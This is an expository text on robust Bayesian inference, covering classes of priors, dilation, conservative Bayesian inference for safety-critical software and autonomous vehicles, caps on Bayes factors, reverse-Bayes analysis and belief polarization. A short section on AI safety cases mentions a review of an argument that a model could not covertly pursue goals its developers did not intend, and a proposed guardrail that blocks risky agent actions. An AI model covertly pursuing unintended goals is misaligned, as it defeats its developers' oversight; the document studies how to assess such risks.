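Few people would hold the priors at the two ends, which put a tenth of the belief on exactly 0 or exactly 2, especially since the 2 comes from the measurement itself. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, therefore also studied narrower classes, including one in which the mixed prior must have a single peak. Sivaganesan applied this kind of restriction to an intelligence test on which a child scores 115. The test's error has a standard deviation of 10, and the base prior for the child's true score is normal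 with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. If ε = 0.1 and every prior in the class gives even odds that the true score is above 100, the posterior probability that it is above 100 ranges only from 89% to 91%.

The range also depends on whether the data agree with the base prior. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, the base prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the measurement error has variance 1, and ε is again 0.1. After a measurement of 1, the interval that has 95% posterior probability under the base prior has between 94.5% and 95.1% across the class. After a more surprising measurement of 3, the range for the corresponding interval is 86% to 96%. A reporter who used only the base prior would state 95% in both cases.

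### Choosing how large the class should be

A class that contains every prior, chosen to satisfy every possible reader, usually gives a range from 0 to 100%, as in the last row of the table. Pericchi says that this class is rarely useful, although it does give some bounds on Bayes factors for the strength of evidence against an exact hypothesis.

Pericchi describes a compromise, the near-ignorance class, which allows any opinion on the main question before the data but not afterwards. One such class contains every double-exponential prior of a chosen width, wherever it is centred. These priors have a sharp peak and tails that fade more slowly than a normal curve's. If the chosen width is a standard deviation of 2, then before the measurement the class allows any probability from 0 to 100% that the quantity is positive. After a measurement of 2, it allows only 90% to 99.7%, even though it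 includes a prior centred on minus a million. Normal priors of the same width would still allow 0 to 100% after the measurement. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the tails fade, and few readers have an opinion about that.

Good's complaint that the end-points of an interval are arbitrary also applies to other classes of priors. An author can choose a small class to get a firm conclusion or a large one to cast doubt on it. Berger's criteria, as Pericchi lists them, are that a class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, extensible to problems with several unknowns, and large enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior. No calculation can show whether a class meets the last criterion, which often conflicts with the first two.

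The best reply is that readers can check whether a stated class includes their own prior. An author can also show results for several classes, as in the table above and in Lund and Iyer's assumptions lattice, or start from a conclusion and find how large the class can be before the conclusion fails. For example, the claim that the quantity is at least 90% likely to be positive holds only if ε is at most about 4%. Readers can then judge whether the base prior deserves that much trust without accepting anyone else's choice of ε.

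Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning partly conflict. If an analyst tightly constrains the probability of the data under the models in a class, the conclusions are robust but the analyst learns nothing from the data. Relaxing this constraint makes learning possible, but the posteriors become brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can alter them greatly. Part of the reason is that the analyst looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, and nobody could have chosen that prior in advance except by luck. The lowest posterior is therefore a poor guide to what a typical reader will conclude, but it is still a valid lower bound for readers whose priors are in the class.

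### When evidence widens the range

Evidence often narrows the range of opinion. In the measurement example, the prior probability of a positive value runs from 45% to 55% when ε = 0.1, and a measurement of 2 shrinks this 10-point range to about 7 points. A measurement of 0 would have widened it to between 43% and 57%. In some problems the range widens whatever the result, an effect called dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993.

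*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates dilation with two coins. One is fair and the other has an unknown bias, so the class of priors allows it any probability of heads from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both. Before you see either result, the probability that they match is exactly 1/2 under every prior in the class, because the fair coin is equally likely to match the other coin whichever way the other lands. You then learn that the fair coin landed heads. The coins now match only if the other coin also landed heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the fair coin landed tails would have had the same effect, so you could have predicted this loss of precision before looking.

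Dilation is easier to accept when the class of priors represents different readers. Each reader has a definite opinion about the second coin, and each moves from 1/2 to a different probability of a match after seeing how the fair coin landed. They agreed beforehand only because the fair coin made the probability of a match 1/2 whatever they believed about the second coin. The wider range correctly reflects that they now disagree. Dilation is more troubling when the class represents one person, who seems to know less after learning something.

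Some researchers respond by changing how the person updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that imprecise probabilities require a choice of updating rule, and that choosing one means making an assumption about how information came to be missing. Some rules have the opposite problem, contraction, in which the range narrows whatever happens, "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules that allow such narrowing. These rules may suit one person with a vague opinion, but they are of little use to a reporter whose readers will each apply Bayes' theorem to their own prior.

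*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* instead adds confidences about which probabilities are right. In this model, a person's overall confidence in a match effectively does not dilate, although the proof relies partly on a conjecture. The approach resembles Good's bell curve of log-odds. However, someone must supply the extra confidences, and readers may disagree about those as well.

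### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer assessing safety-critical software may have good grounds for a few statements about how reliable a system is, but hardly ever for a complete prior. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for this situation. In CBI, the assessor considers the class of all priors that agree with those statements and reports the worst posterior that any of them produces.

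*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) from robust analysis, which measures the gap between the lowest and highest posteriors across the class of priors. In CBI, a large gap does not matter if the worst posterior is still good enough to accept the system.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how far autonomous vehicles must drive without a death before an assessor can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose the developers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that they achieved it. This confidence might come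 from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car.

Many priors agree with this statement. After a record with no deaths, the worst of them puts 90% on a vehicle that only just meets the developers' goal, because the clean record supports this vehicle less than any safer one. It puts the other 10% on a vehicle only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because of all the unacceptable vehicles this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. The whole problem then reduces to a comparison between two definite hypotheses:

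posterior odds = prior odds × e^(n × (b − g))

Here n is the number of miles without a death, b is the human death rate per mile and g is the developers' goal. A confidence of 95% means posterior odds of 19. The prior odds are 9, so the clean record has to give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

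A well-known RAND Corporation study used a classical test and arrived at 275 million miles. Its 95% has a different meaning, which is that if the vehicles were more dangerous than human drivers, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. The smaller figure of 69 million relies on a strong prior statement from the assessor. CBI protects only against assumptions the assessor has *not* made, so if the 90% is too optimistic, the 69 million is too.

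The assumptions can matter even more after an accident. Suppose there has been one death, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the classical test needs 243 million miles, while CBI needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. This is because the worst prior now assumes that a vehicle meeting the goal has the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A vehicle that safe would almost never have a fatal accident, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not that safe. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹² instead, CBI would need about 2.2 billion miles.

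When a system changes, the amount of further testing needed can depend heavily on the assessor's confidence that the change has not increased the risk. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the vehicle has completed its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city's requirement because the assessor no longer has a direct statement about the vehicle's safety, only a weaker one about how the cities compare.

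Salako and Muhammad compare the evidence an assessor needs with a complete prior and with only a few statements about that prior. Their example is software that must respond correctly to separate demands, such as a protection system in a nuclear power plant. The assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If the assessor considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, 4,602 successes in a row are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, the worst case among priors that match those probabilities requires 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior within each range. Dividing the ranges more finely brings the worst case closer to the result from the complete prior.

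Which prior is worst depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a death rate is not the one that gives the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who borrows the worst prior from a different question will always err towards optimism, because the worst prior for the question at hand is by definition the most pessimistic one.

### Worst cases in AI safety arguments

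*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies CBI to an AI-related safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its illustrative example is a monitor that watches an autonomous vehicle's driving decisions and intervenes when one looks dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. The assessor states that the total probability of these failures cannot be zero and is 90% confident that the monitor meets its accuracy target.

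Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the records distinguish the two types of failure. Suppose the monitor then makes one unnecessary intervention. If the records identify the type of failure, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no amount of later success can restore it. This happens because the assessor's statements permit a prior under which an accurate monitor may miss dangers but never intervenes unnecessarily, so one unnecessary intervention rules out every accurate monitor. If the records show only that some failure occurred, the worst-case confidence stays above zero, and further successes can raise it to 95% again.

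Salako and Muhammad (2025) argued that a confidence of zero is not absurd, even after billions of correct decisions, because the worst case can only be as severe as the assessor's own statements allow. The remedy is to justify one more statement. In the monitor example, if the assessor has evidence that each type of failure has at least some tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹⁵, then a finite number of successes is enough. This is a good defence of the method, but it also means that a worst-case figure can reflect a gap in the assessor's statements more than it reflects the system.

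CBI needs a long record of similar trials, which is hard to get for a system that keeps changing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), CBI could reduce vehicle testing to a feasible level when there is already fairly high confidence in the vehicle. But it also says that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably can't support claims about a new version, because nobody can explain how the models work. There may be no record at all for the most uncertain risks from advanced AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that an argument can rest on direct measurements of a system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on theory when uncertainty is very high.

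Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a simpler kind of worst-case reasoning to a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They examined part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. One of their methods adds up the probabilities that each component is false. If each probability is 0.7%, the chance that at least one component is false cannot exceed about 5%, however the components depend on one another. But this method requires 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for a small part of the case, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence about uncertain future events.

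Putting numbers on individual pieces of evidence has also been difficult. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Two reviewers weighed some of the evidence with confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

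In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues propose a worst-case check on an AI's individual actions. They keep the prior fixed and look for a cautious hypothesis about the world among those that remain plausible given the evidence. They use this hypothesis to bound the probability that an action causes harm. A safety system could block the action if the bound is too high, even if the most probable hypothesis predicts no harm. Turning these bounds into practical guardrails is still an open problem.

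## Limits on the strength of evidence, and the prior a reader needs to act

Scientists often ask whether an unknown quantity has one exact value, such as whether a drug has no effect or a coin is exactly fair. The rival hypothesis, that the quantity has some other value, is composite. A likelihood ratio that averages over those other values, called a Bayes factor, depends on how a reader weights them. A reporter can still say how strong the evidence could be for any reader in a stated class, and how large a prior a reader would need to act on it.

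### Testing an exact value

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. Statisticians often divide the gap between the estimate and the exact value by the standard error, and call the result z. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from the exact value, in either direction, if the exact value is right. A z of 1.96 gives p = 0.05, the conventional threshold for "statistical significance".

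The hypothesis that a parameter has one exact value gives the data a definite probability. The alternative, that it has some other value, does so only with a parameter prior, which states how probable each of the other values is if the exact value is wrong. This prior plays the same role for a continuous quantity as internal weights do for a list of scenarios.

Suppose a researcher takes n measurements to test whether a quantity is exactly zero, and each has a normally distributed error with variance σ². If the quantity is zero, the average of the measurements has variance σ²/n. If it is not, suppose the parameter prior is a normal curve centred on zero with variance σ², the same as that of one measurement. The average then has variance σ² + σ²/n. Dividing the height of the first curve at the observed average by the height of the second gives a formula that appears in Robert (2013), in *On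 the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*:

Bayes factor for the exact value = √(1 + n) × exp[−n × z² / (2 × (1 + n))]

Every row of the table has z = 1.96, and so p = 0.05. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| Measurements | Distance of the estimate from zero | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Posterior for exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.02σ | 14.7 | 94% |

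At the same p-value, 10 measurements slightly favour the alternative, but 10,000 favour the exact value by about 15 to 1. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, which Harold Jeffreys described in 1939 and Lindley presented as a paradox in 1957. Robert notes that with 16,818 measurements, a reader who began at even odds would be 95% sure of the exact value, even though a conventional test would reject it at the 5% level.

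The second column shows why. In a large sample, an estimate with a z of 1.96 is very close to zero. The alternative gives most of its weight to values much further from zero, which make such an estimate very improbable. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that the penalty for spreading the weight widely is often called the Ockham factor, after Ockham's razor.

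*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives an example with 98,451 births, of which 49,581 were boys. A test of whether exactly half of births are boys gives p = 0.023. If the parameter prior treats every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the Bayes factor is about 19 in favour of exactly half, and even prior odds give a 95% posterior probability for exactly half. But this prior gives 90% boys as much weight as 51%. If the parameter prior covers only proportions from 48% to 52%, the same weight is spread over a range 25 times narrower, and the Bayes factor falls to about 0.77, which slightly favours the alternative.

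An author who chooses a very wide parameter prior in order to seem neutral therefore favours the exact value. Robert shows that widening the prior has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the sample. If the width grows without limit, so does the Bayes factor for the exact value, whatever the data. He does not consider this a paradox, because someone with no idea what the alternative value might be has no alternative to choose.

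### Replies to the Jeffreys–Lindley effect

The table compares separate studies that happen to have the same z. In a single growing study, z would not stay at 1.96. As Robert points out, if the exact value is wrong, z keeps rising as data accumulate, and both the p-value and the Bayes factor eventually lead to rejecting that value. The effect is no reason to expect Bayes factors to go wrong in the long run, but readers cannot convert a p-value into a Bayes factor without knowing the sample size and the parameter prior.

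Some statisticians would change the prior. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the paradox by using priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. This helps readers who have no view about how large the effect might be, but a reader with a definite view will still get a Bayes factor that changes with the sample size.

*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions testing a small interval instead of an exact value as a way around the paradox. One uniform prior can then cover every proportion of boys. Under that prior, the interval from 49.9% to 50.1% has a probability of 0.2% before the birth data and about 5% after. The data multiply its odds by about 26, so they favour a proportion near one half over the rest of the range. The 95% posterior came from combining a factor of similar size with a 50% prior on exactly half.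 A reader who saw only the two posteriors, 95% and 5%, might think the analyses disagreed about the evidence.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, treat an exact value as an approximation to a small interval around it. The approximation is good if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error on each side. For the births, that means an interval within about 49.96% to 50.04%. Few people care about such a narrow range, so with a sample this large, a researcher should say which interval matters and test it.

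The conflict with p-values arises mostly with such precise hypotheses. According to Berger (2003), the two approaches often give similar numbers for one-sided questions, such as whether a treatment does more good than harm.

### Caps on the Bayes factor

A reporter who does not want to choose a parameter prior can calculate the largest Bayes factor against the exact value that any prior in a class allows. No average can exceed its largest component, so the alternative can never make the data more probable than its best single value does. The best value is the estimate itself. With normal errors, the data are exp(z²/2) times as probable under that value as under the exact value being tested, which gives:

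largest Bayes factor against the exact value = exp(z²/2)

When z = 1.96 (two-sided p = 0.05), the likelihood ratio against the exact value is at most 6.8, whatever prior is placed on the parameter under the alternative. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, credit this result to Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963). A reader who starts with even odds therefore cannot bring the probability of the exact value below about 13%, although many people take p = 0.05 to mean that it is 5%.

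A prior reaches this cap only by putting all its weight on the observed estimate, which is unrealistic, so Berger and Sellke also calculated caps for three narrower classes of priors. The table gives the largest Bayes factor against the exact value in each class.

| Class of parameter priors | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prior | 6.8 | 28 | 225 |
| Symmetric around the exact value | 3.4 | 14 | 113 |
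| Symmetric, with weight that never rises further from the exact value | 2.4 | 8.2 | 55 |
| Normal curves of any width centred on the exact value | 2.1 | 6.5 | 42 |

They thought the third class would seem reasonable to many people, because its priors do not single out any alternative value. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, found similar conflicts with p-values for counts of successes and failures.

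Sellke and colleagues derived a cap that requires only the p-value. If the exact value is right, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the exact value is wrong, small p-values should be more common. They describe this with a family of curves:

density of p under the alternative = ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1

The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values crowd towards zero. For a given p, the density is highest when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives:

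largest Bayes factor against the exact value = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

The formula applies when p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and above that the cap is 1. It gives a cap of about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and 13.9 at p = 0.005. Sellke and colleagues show that the same cap holds for any prior on this family's parameter, and for a much larger class of alternatives in which p-values become more and more concentrated near zero. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) traces the cap to Vovk (1993) and notes that one-sided tests can exceed it slightly.

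These caps are low, even for a result that journals call significant, because real effects, like null effects, rarely produce p-values near 0.05. Sellke and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a laboratory tests many drugs, half of which have a negligible effect. Among the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% have a negligible effect, however strong the others are, and the share is typically close to half. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 occurs in 1% of tests of useless drugs and in at most 3.7% of tests of effective ones. If the effective drugs have an average z of 4, they produce such p-values less often than useless drugs do, because most of the effective drugs' p-values are far smaller.

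### What the caps leave out

A cap can show that evidence is weak but not that it is strong. Berger and Sellke make this point about their own results, using the example of a single measurement whose errors follow a Cauchy curve, which produces extreme errors fairly often. If the measurement is 200 units from the exact value, the p-value is 0.0032 and the cap for the third class in the table is nearly 300. But if the parameter prior is a normal curve about as wide as the error, the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1. The measurement then requires an extreme error under either hypothesis, so it hardly distinguishes them.

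The caps also ignore the sample size. In the earlier example with 10,000 measurements, the cap of 6.8 on the evidence against the exact value was correct, but under the stated parameter prior, the data were 14.7 times more probable if the exact value was right. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) raises this objection to the p-value formula and proposes a bound that changes with the sample size. A reporter who uses the older caps should at least give the sample size beside them.

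Changing the class can change the cap considerably. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares the cap of 2.45 at p = 0.05 with one of 7.55, which Held and Ott derived from a different family of curves for the p-value. For normal errors, no prior can give more than 6.8, so 7.55 is a valid cap but higher than necessary. According to Berger and Sellke, the cap over all possible priors becomes useless when there are many unknown quantities, because a prior concentrated on the best combination of values is increasingly unreasonable. The p-value formula is less affected. Sellke and colleagues compared it with the largest Bayes factor from a class of bell-shaped priors for 30 unknowns, and that Bayes factor was still only about 2.7 at p = 0.05.

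Sellke and colleagues admit that their cap is biased against the exact value, because it assumes the best-fitting alternative. When researchers can specify the alternative, they recommend a proper Bayes factor or a related method. They keep the cap mainly for checking whether a model fits when nobody has a rival model in mind. Berger and Sellke prefer to give readers a graph of the Bayes factor for many parameter priors, so each reader can find the prior whose centre and width best match their own opinion. Such a graph is more informative than a cap, and it is practical when the parameter prior has only one or two adjustable features.

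### Working backwards to the prior

Readers who find a prior hard to state may find it easier to judge one that someone else puts in front of them. Good proposed in 1950 that people could fix a conclusion and use Bayes' theorem to find the prior it requires. Rearranging the odds form gives:

required prior odds = desired posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, call this reverse-Bayes analysis. They retell Good's example of a person trying to guess random digits by extrasensory perception. Each correct guess has a probability of 1/10 by chance and 1 if the power exists and never fails, so n correct guesses in a row give a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on the power were above 10⁻²⁰ should think it more likely than not. After three, anyone whose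 prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still think it less likely than not. Sceptics and believers can accept both statements without agreeing on a prior. Sceptics may want to add cheating to the hypotheses, since a successful cheat would also guess every digit.

Reverse-Bayes analysis also shows how much prior belief in an effect someone needs before a significant result can make them confident of it. With the cap of 2.5, Held and colleagues calculate that p = 0.05 can leave a 5% chance of no effect, as many scientists assume it does, only for someone whose prior for no effect was at most about 11%. With Held and Ott's looser cap, the limit is 28%. At p = 0.005 and the 13.9 cap, the limit is about 42%, which still excludes readers who began at even odds.

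Berger and Sellke had used similar reasoning. They found that even with the symmetric parameter prior that most favours rejection, the probability of the exact value must start at about 15% for p = 0.05 to lower it to 5%. They doubted that a researcher who announced such a prior would persuade anyone, yet a researcher who reports only the p-value can reject the exact value without mentioning a prior.

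Robert Matthews applied the same reasoning to the size of an effect. His method, the Analysis of Credibility, takes a significant result and asks how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced. The sceptic's prior is a normal curve centred on no effect. If the study's 95% interval runs from L to U, then the prior that just brings "no effect" back into the posterior interval has 95% of its weight between −S and S, where:

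S = (U − L)² / (4 × √(U × L))

Held and colleagues apply this to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The estimated log odds ratio for death was −0.53, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to −0.25, which gives S = 0.18. A reader can therefore doubt the benefit if they had good reason, before the trial, to think that steroids were unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than about 16%. Such a prior is equivalent to an earlier trial with 1,038 patients in each group and 389 deaths in each. That is more deaths than RECOVERY recorded, so the doubt is hard to justify without other evidence.

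An analyst can work backwards from a posterior to the prior it requires, then publish that prior and leave readers to compare it with what they know. Readers can then see what the conclusion assumes. Critics say this allows cheating, because an analyst can choose whatever prior produces the desired posterior, and it would be cheating if the analyst presented that prior as their own. Readers must still judge whether the required prior is reasonable, and a partisan may declare almost any prior reasonable after seeing the data. Held and colleagues suggest checking the prior against other studies where possible, including attempts to repeat the original one.

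More than one prior can also give the same Bayes factor. In the RECOVERY example, two parameter priors of very different widths each give a Bayes factor of exactly 10 against no effect, which Held and colleagues take as the limit for strong evidence. The narrow prior represents a reader who expected any effect to be small. The wide one is more than 100 times as wide, represents a reader who expected almost any effect, even an enormous one, and weakens the evidence through the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. Held and colleagues use the narrow prior because the wide one expresses ignorance rather than scepticism.

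### The threshold prior

Working backwards is particularly useful when the conclusion is a decision. Suppose inspectors scan a bridge and get a reading that is 20 times as probable if the bridge has a dangerous crack as if it does not. Repairing it now would cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if there is a crack. The owner should therefore repair it if the probability of a crack is above 10%, because the expected damage prevented then exceeds the cost of the repair.

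Let t be the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile and LR the likelihood ratio. A reader should act if:

prior odds × LR ≥ t / (1 − t)

Dividing by LR and turning the odds back into a probability gives the threshold prior, the smallest prior that the evidence would raise to t:

threshold prior = t / [t + (1 − t) × LR]

After the scan, anyone whose prior probability of a dangerous crack was at least 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 20), or about 0.55% (1 in 181 such bridges), should favour repairing the bridge. Someone whose prior was above 10% would have repaired it without the scan, so the reading changes the decision only for people with priors between 0.55% and 10%.

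Readers with different costs need a different t. A short table covers many of them:

| Probability needed to act | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 17% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 79% | 49% | 28% |

The 10% row is also useful if experts agree only that the ratio lies between 5 and 50. Readers with priors above about 2.2% should act even if the ratio is 5, and readers with priors below about 0.2% should not act even if it is 50. For readers in between, the decision depends on the ratio. A reader with a prior of 1%, for example, should act if the ratio is at least 11. These readers have a reason to seek a better estimate of the ratio, while the other readers can ignore the experts' disagreement.

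Putting a cap on the Bayes factor into the same formula gives only a minimum for the threshold prior. Suppose a study reports p = 0.05 for a side effect, and a hospital would act at a 10% probability that the effect is real. If the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2.5, the threshold prior is at least 4.3%. Anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the cap and has a smaller prior should not act on this study alone. Someone with a larger prior may still not have enough reason to act, because their own Bayes factor could be well below 2.5.

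### Whether a decision needs a posterior

One objection is that nobody can act on a likelihood ratio alone. The owner of the bridge needs the posterior probability of a crack to decide whether the repair is justified. Robert also treats a statistical test as a step towards an action, and the harm a wrong answer would do determines the threshold for choosing between the hypotheses.

Every decision-maker needs a prior, at least implicitly, but the reporter doesn't have to supply it. Readers with very different priors can all follow the advice "Repair the bridge if you thought the chance of a crack was at least 0.55%." Following it is also easier than stating a prior, because a reader who can't say whether their prior was 2% or 8% can still tell that it was above 0.55%. Hildreth's statistician could send the same advice to a distant client without knowing what the client believes.

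The advice helps least when a reader's prior is close to the threshold. People may have little idea whether their prior for a rare event is 0.3% or 0.8%, and the calculation can't help them decide. They may do better to look for data on how often such cracks occur, or to order a second scan. Readers also have to compare the threshold with the prior they held before the scan. Someone who became more worried after hearing about the reading would count it twice if they used their new opinion instead.

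A group that must make one decision, such as a council that owns the bridge, can't leave each member to act on a personal prior. If every councillor's prior is above the 0.55% threshold, they can still agree on the repair without settling their other differences. If only some are, the councillors need to settle whether a crack was more or less likely than about 1 in 180 before the scan. Someone then has to choose a prior or a voting rule for the group, and that should be the council rather than the inspector who reports the scan, because the council is answerable for the decision.

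## When people disagree about the likelihoods

A threshold prior helps only readers who accept the likelihood ratio used to calculate it. Reporting ratios works best when people differ in their priors but agree on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. People often disagree about those probabilities too.

Suppose an inspector examines a machine for a hidden fault and finds nothing. Maya thinks inspections are reliable. She expects an inspector to find nothing 20% of the time if there is a fault and 90% of the time if there is none, with false alarms in the other 10%. Her likelihood ratio for a fault is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Tom thinks inspectors rarely look in the right place, and that anyone hiding a fault also cleans up the harmless marks that cause false alarms. He puts the same two probabilities at 95% and 90%, so his ratio is about 1.06. If both started with a 20%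 probability of a fault, Maya would now put it at about 5% and Tom at about 21%.

A reader who isn't sure how good inspections are can average the two views. Someone who thinks Maya and Tom are equally likely to be right, whether or not there is a fault, would put the probability of a clean report given a fault at 0.575, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.64. Anyone who gives Maya's view more than about a 7% chance should think a fault is less likely after a clean report. A reporter can therefore publish both ratios and add that the clean report is evidence against a fault for almost everyone, though people will disagree about how strong it is.

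### When the same evidence pushes people apart

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

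To find out when this can happen, Jern and colleagues studied pairs of people who agree on how all the variables are connected and on every conditional probability, and differ only in their priors for the variables that nothing else in the model influences. If those variables can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. If a background factor affects the evidence by a separate route, as the quality of inspections does, they may move in opposite directions. When Jern and colleagues filled in such models with random probabilities, the two people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of cases. Real disputes don't have random probabilities, so these figures show only that the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities.

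They apply the idea to a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original view, and many psychologists took this as a clear sign of irrationality. But suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and thinks there is a 20% chance that most experts agree with them. Suppose also that, because of researchers' bias, studies reach the right answer 90% of the time when most experts are right but only half the time when most experts are wrong.

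This supporter thinks that if the death penalty works, the experts are probably wrong, so conflicting studies would not be surprising. If it doesn't work, the supporter thinks the experts are probably right and the studies should mostly agree. The supporter therefore considers the conflicting pair about 1.8 times as probable if the death penalty works, and raises the probability that it works from 80% to 88%. An opponent with the opposite opinions lowers it from 20% to 12%.

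Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that participants reasoned this way. In their own experiment, 417 people saw how common four diseases were and then read two contradictory test results for a patient. In one group, the results named the most common disease and a rare one. The rare one was probably the mistake, so people should have become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was still to become less confident. People took the background information into account, but many did not update in line with the model. *Rational Irrationality* fits similar models to experimental data on polarization over climate change.

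Bayesian reasoning cannot justify every kind of polarization. Before reading the two studies, the supporter in the example should expect a 30% chance of ending at 96%, a 40% chance of ending at 88% and a 30% chance of ending at 54%. The average, weighted by these chances, must equal the supporter's starting point of 80%. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that real opinions often break this rule, because people sort themselves ideologically and their beliefs then change in predictable ways. According to *Rational Polarization*, anyone who defends such predictable shifts as rational must reject the standard Bayesian assumptions, because different background beliefs alone cannot justify the shifts.

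### Why more data may not bring agreement

Two classical results suggest that enough shared evidence will settle such disputes. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence should come to agree, even if their priors differ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who agree on which events have zero probability will eventually make the same predictions about future observations.

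Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that to come to agree about the truth, people must also know how often each observation occurs under each hypothesis, or at least know enough that no long-run frequency fits both hypotheses. This condition fails when people are uncertain about the likelihoods. The Blackwell–Dubins condition still holds in their model, so people come to agree about future observations. But two people can agree on how many inspections will find nothing and still disagree about whether there is a fault.

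A version of their main example shows how little uncertainty it takes. Suppose a gas detector gives mostly high readings if gas is present and mostly low readings if it is absent. Maya is 99% sure that it is right 70% of the time, give or take a quarter of a percentage point, and Tom is 99% sure of 71%, with the same margin. Both assign the remaining 1% to the possibility that the readings mean nothing, in which case any share of high readings is equally probable.

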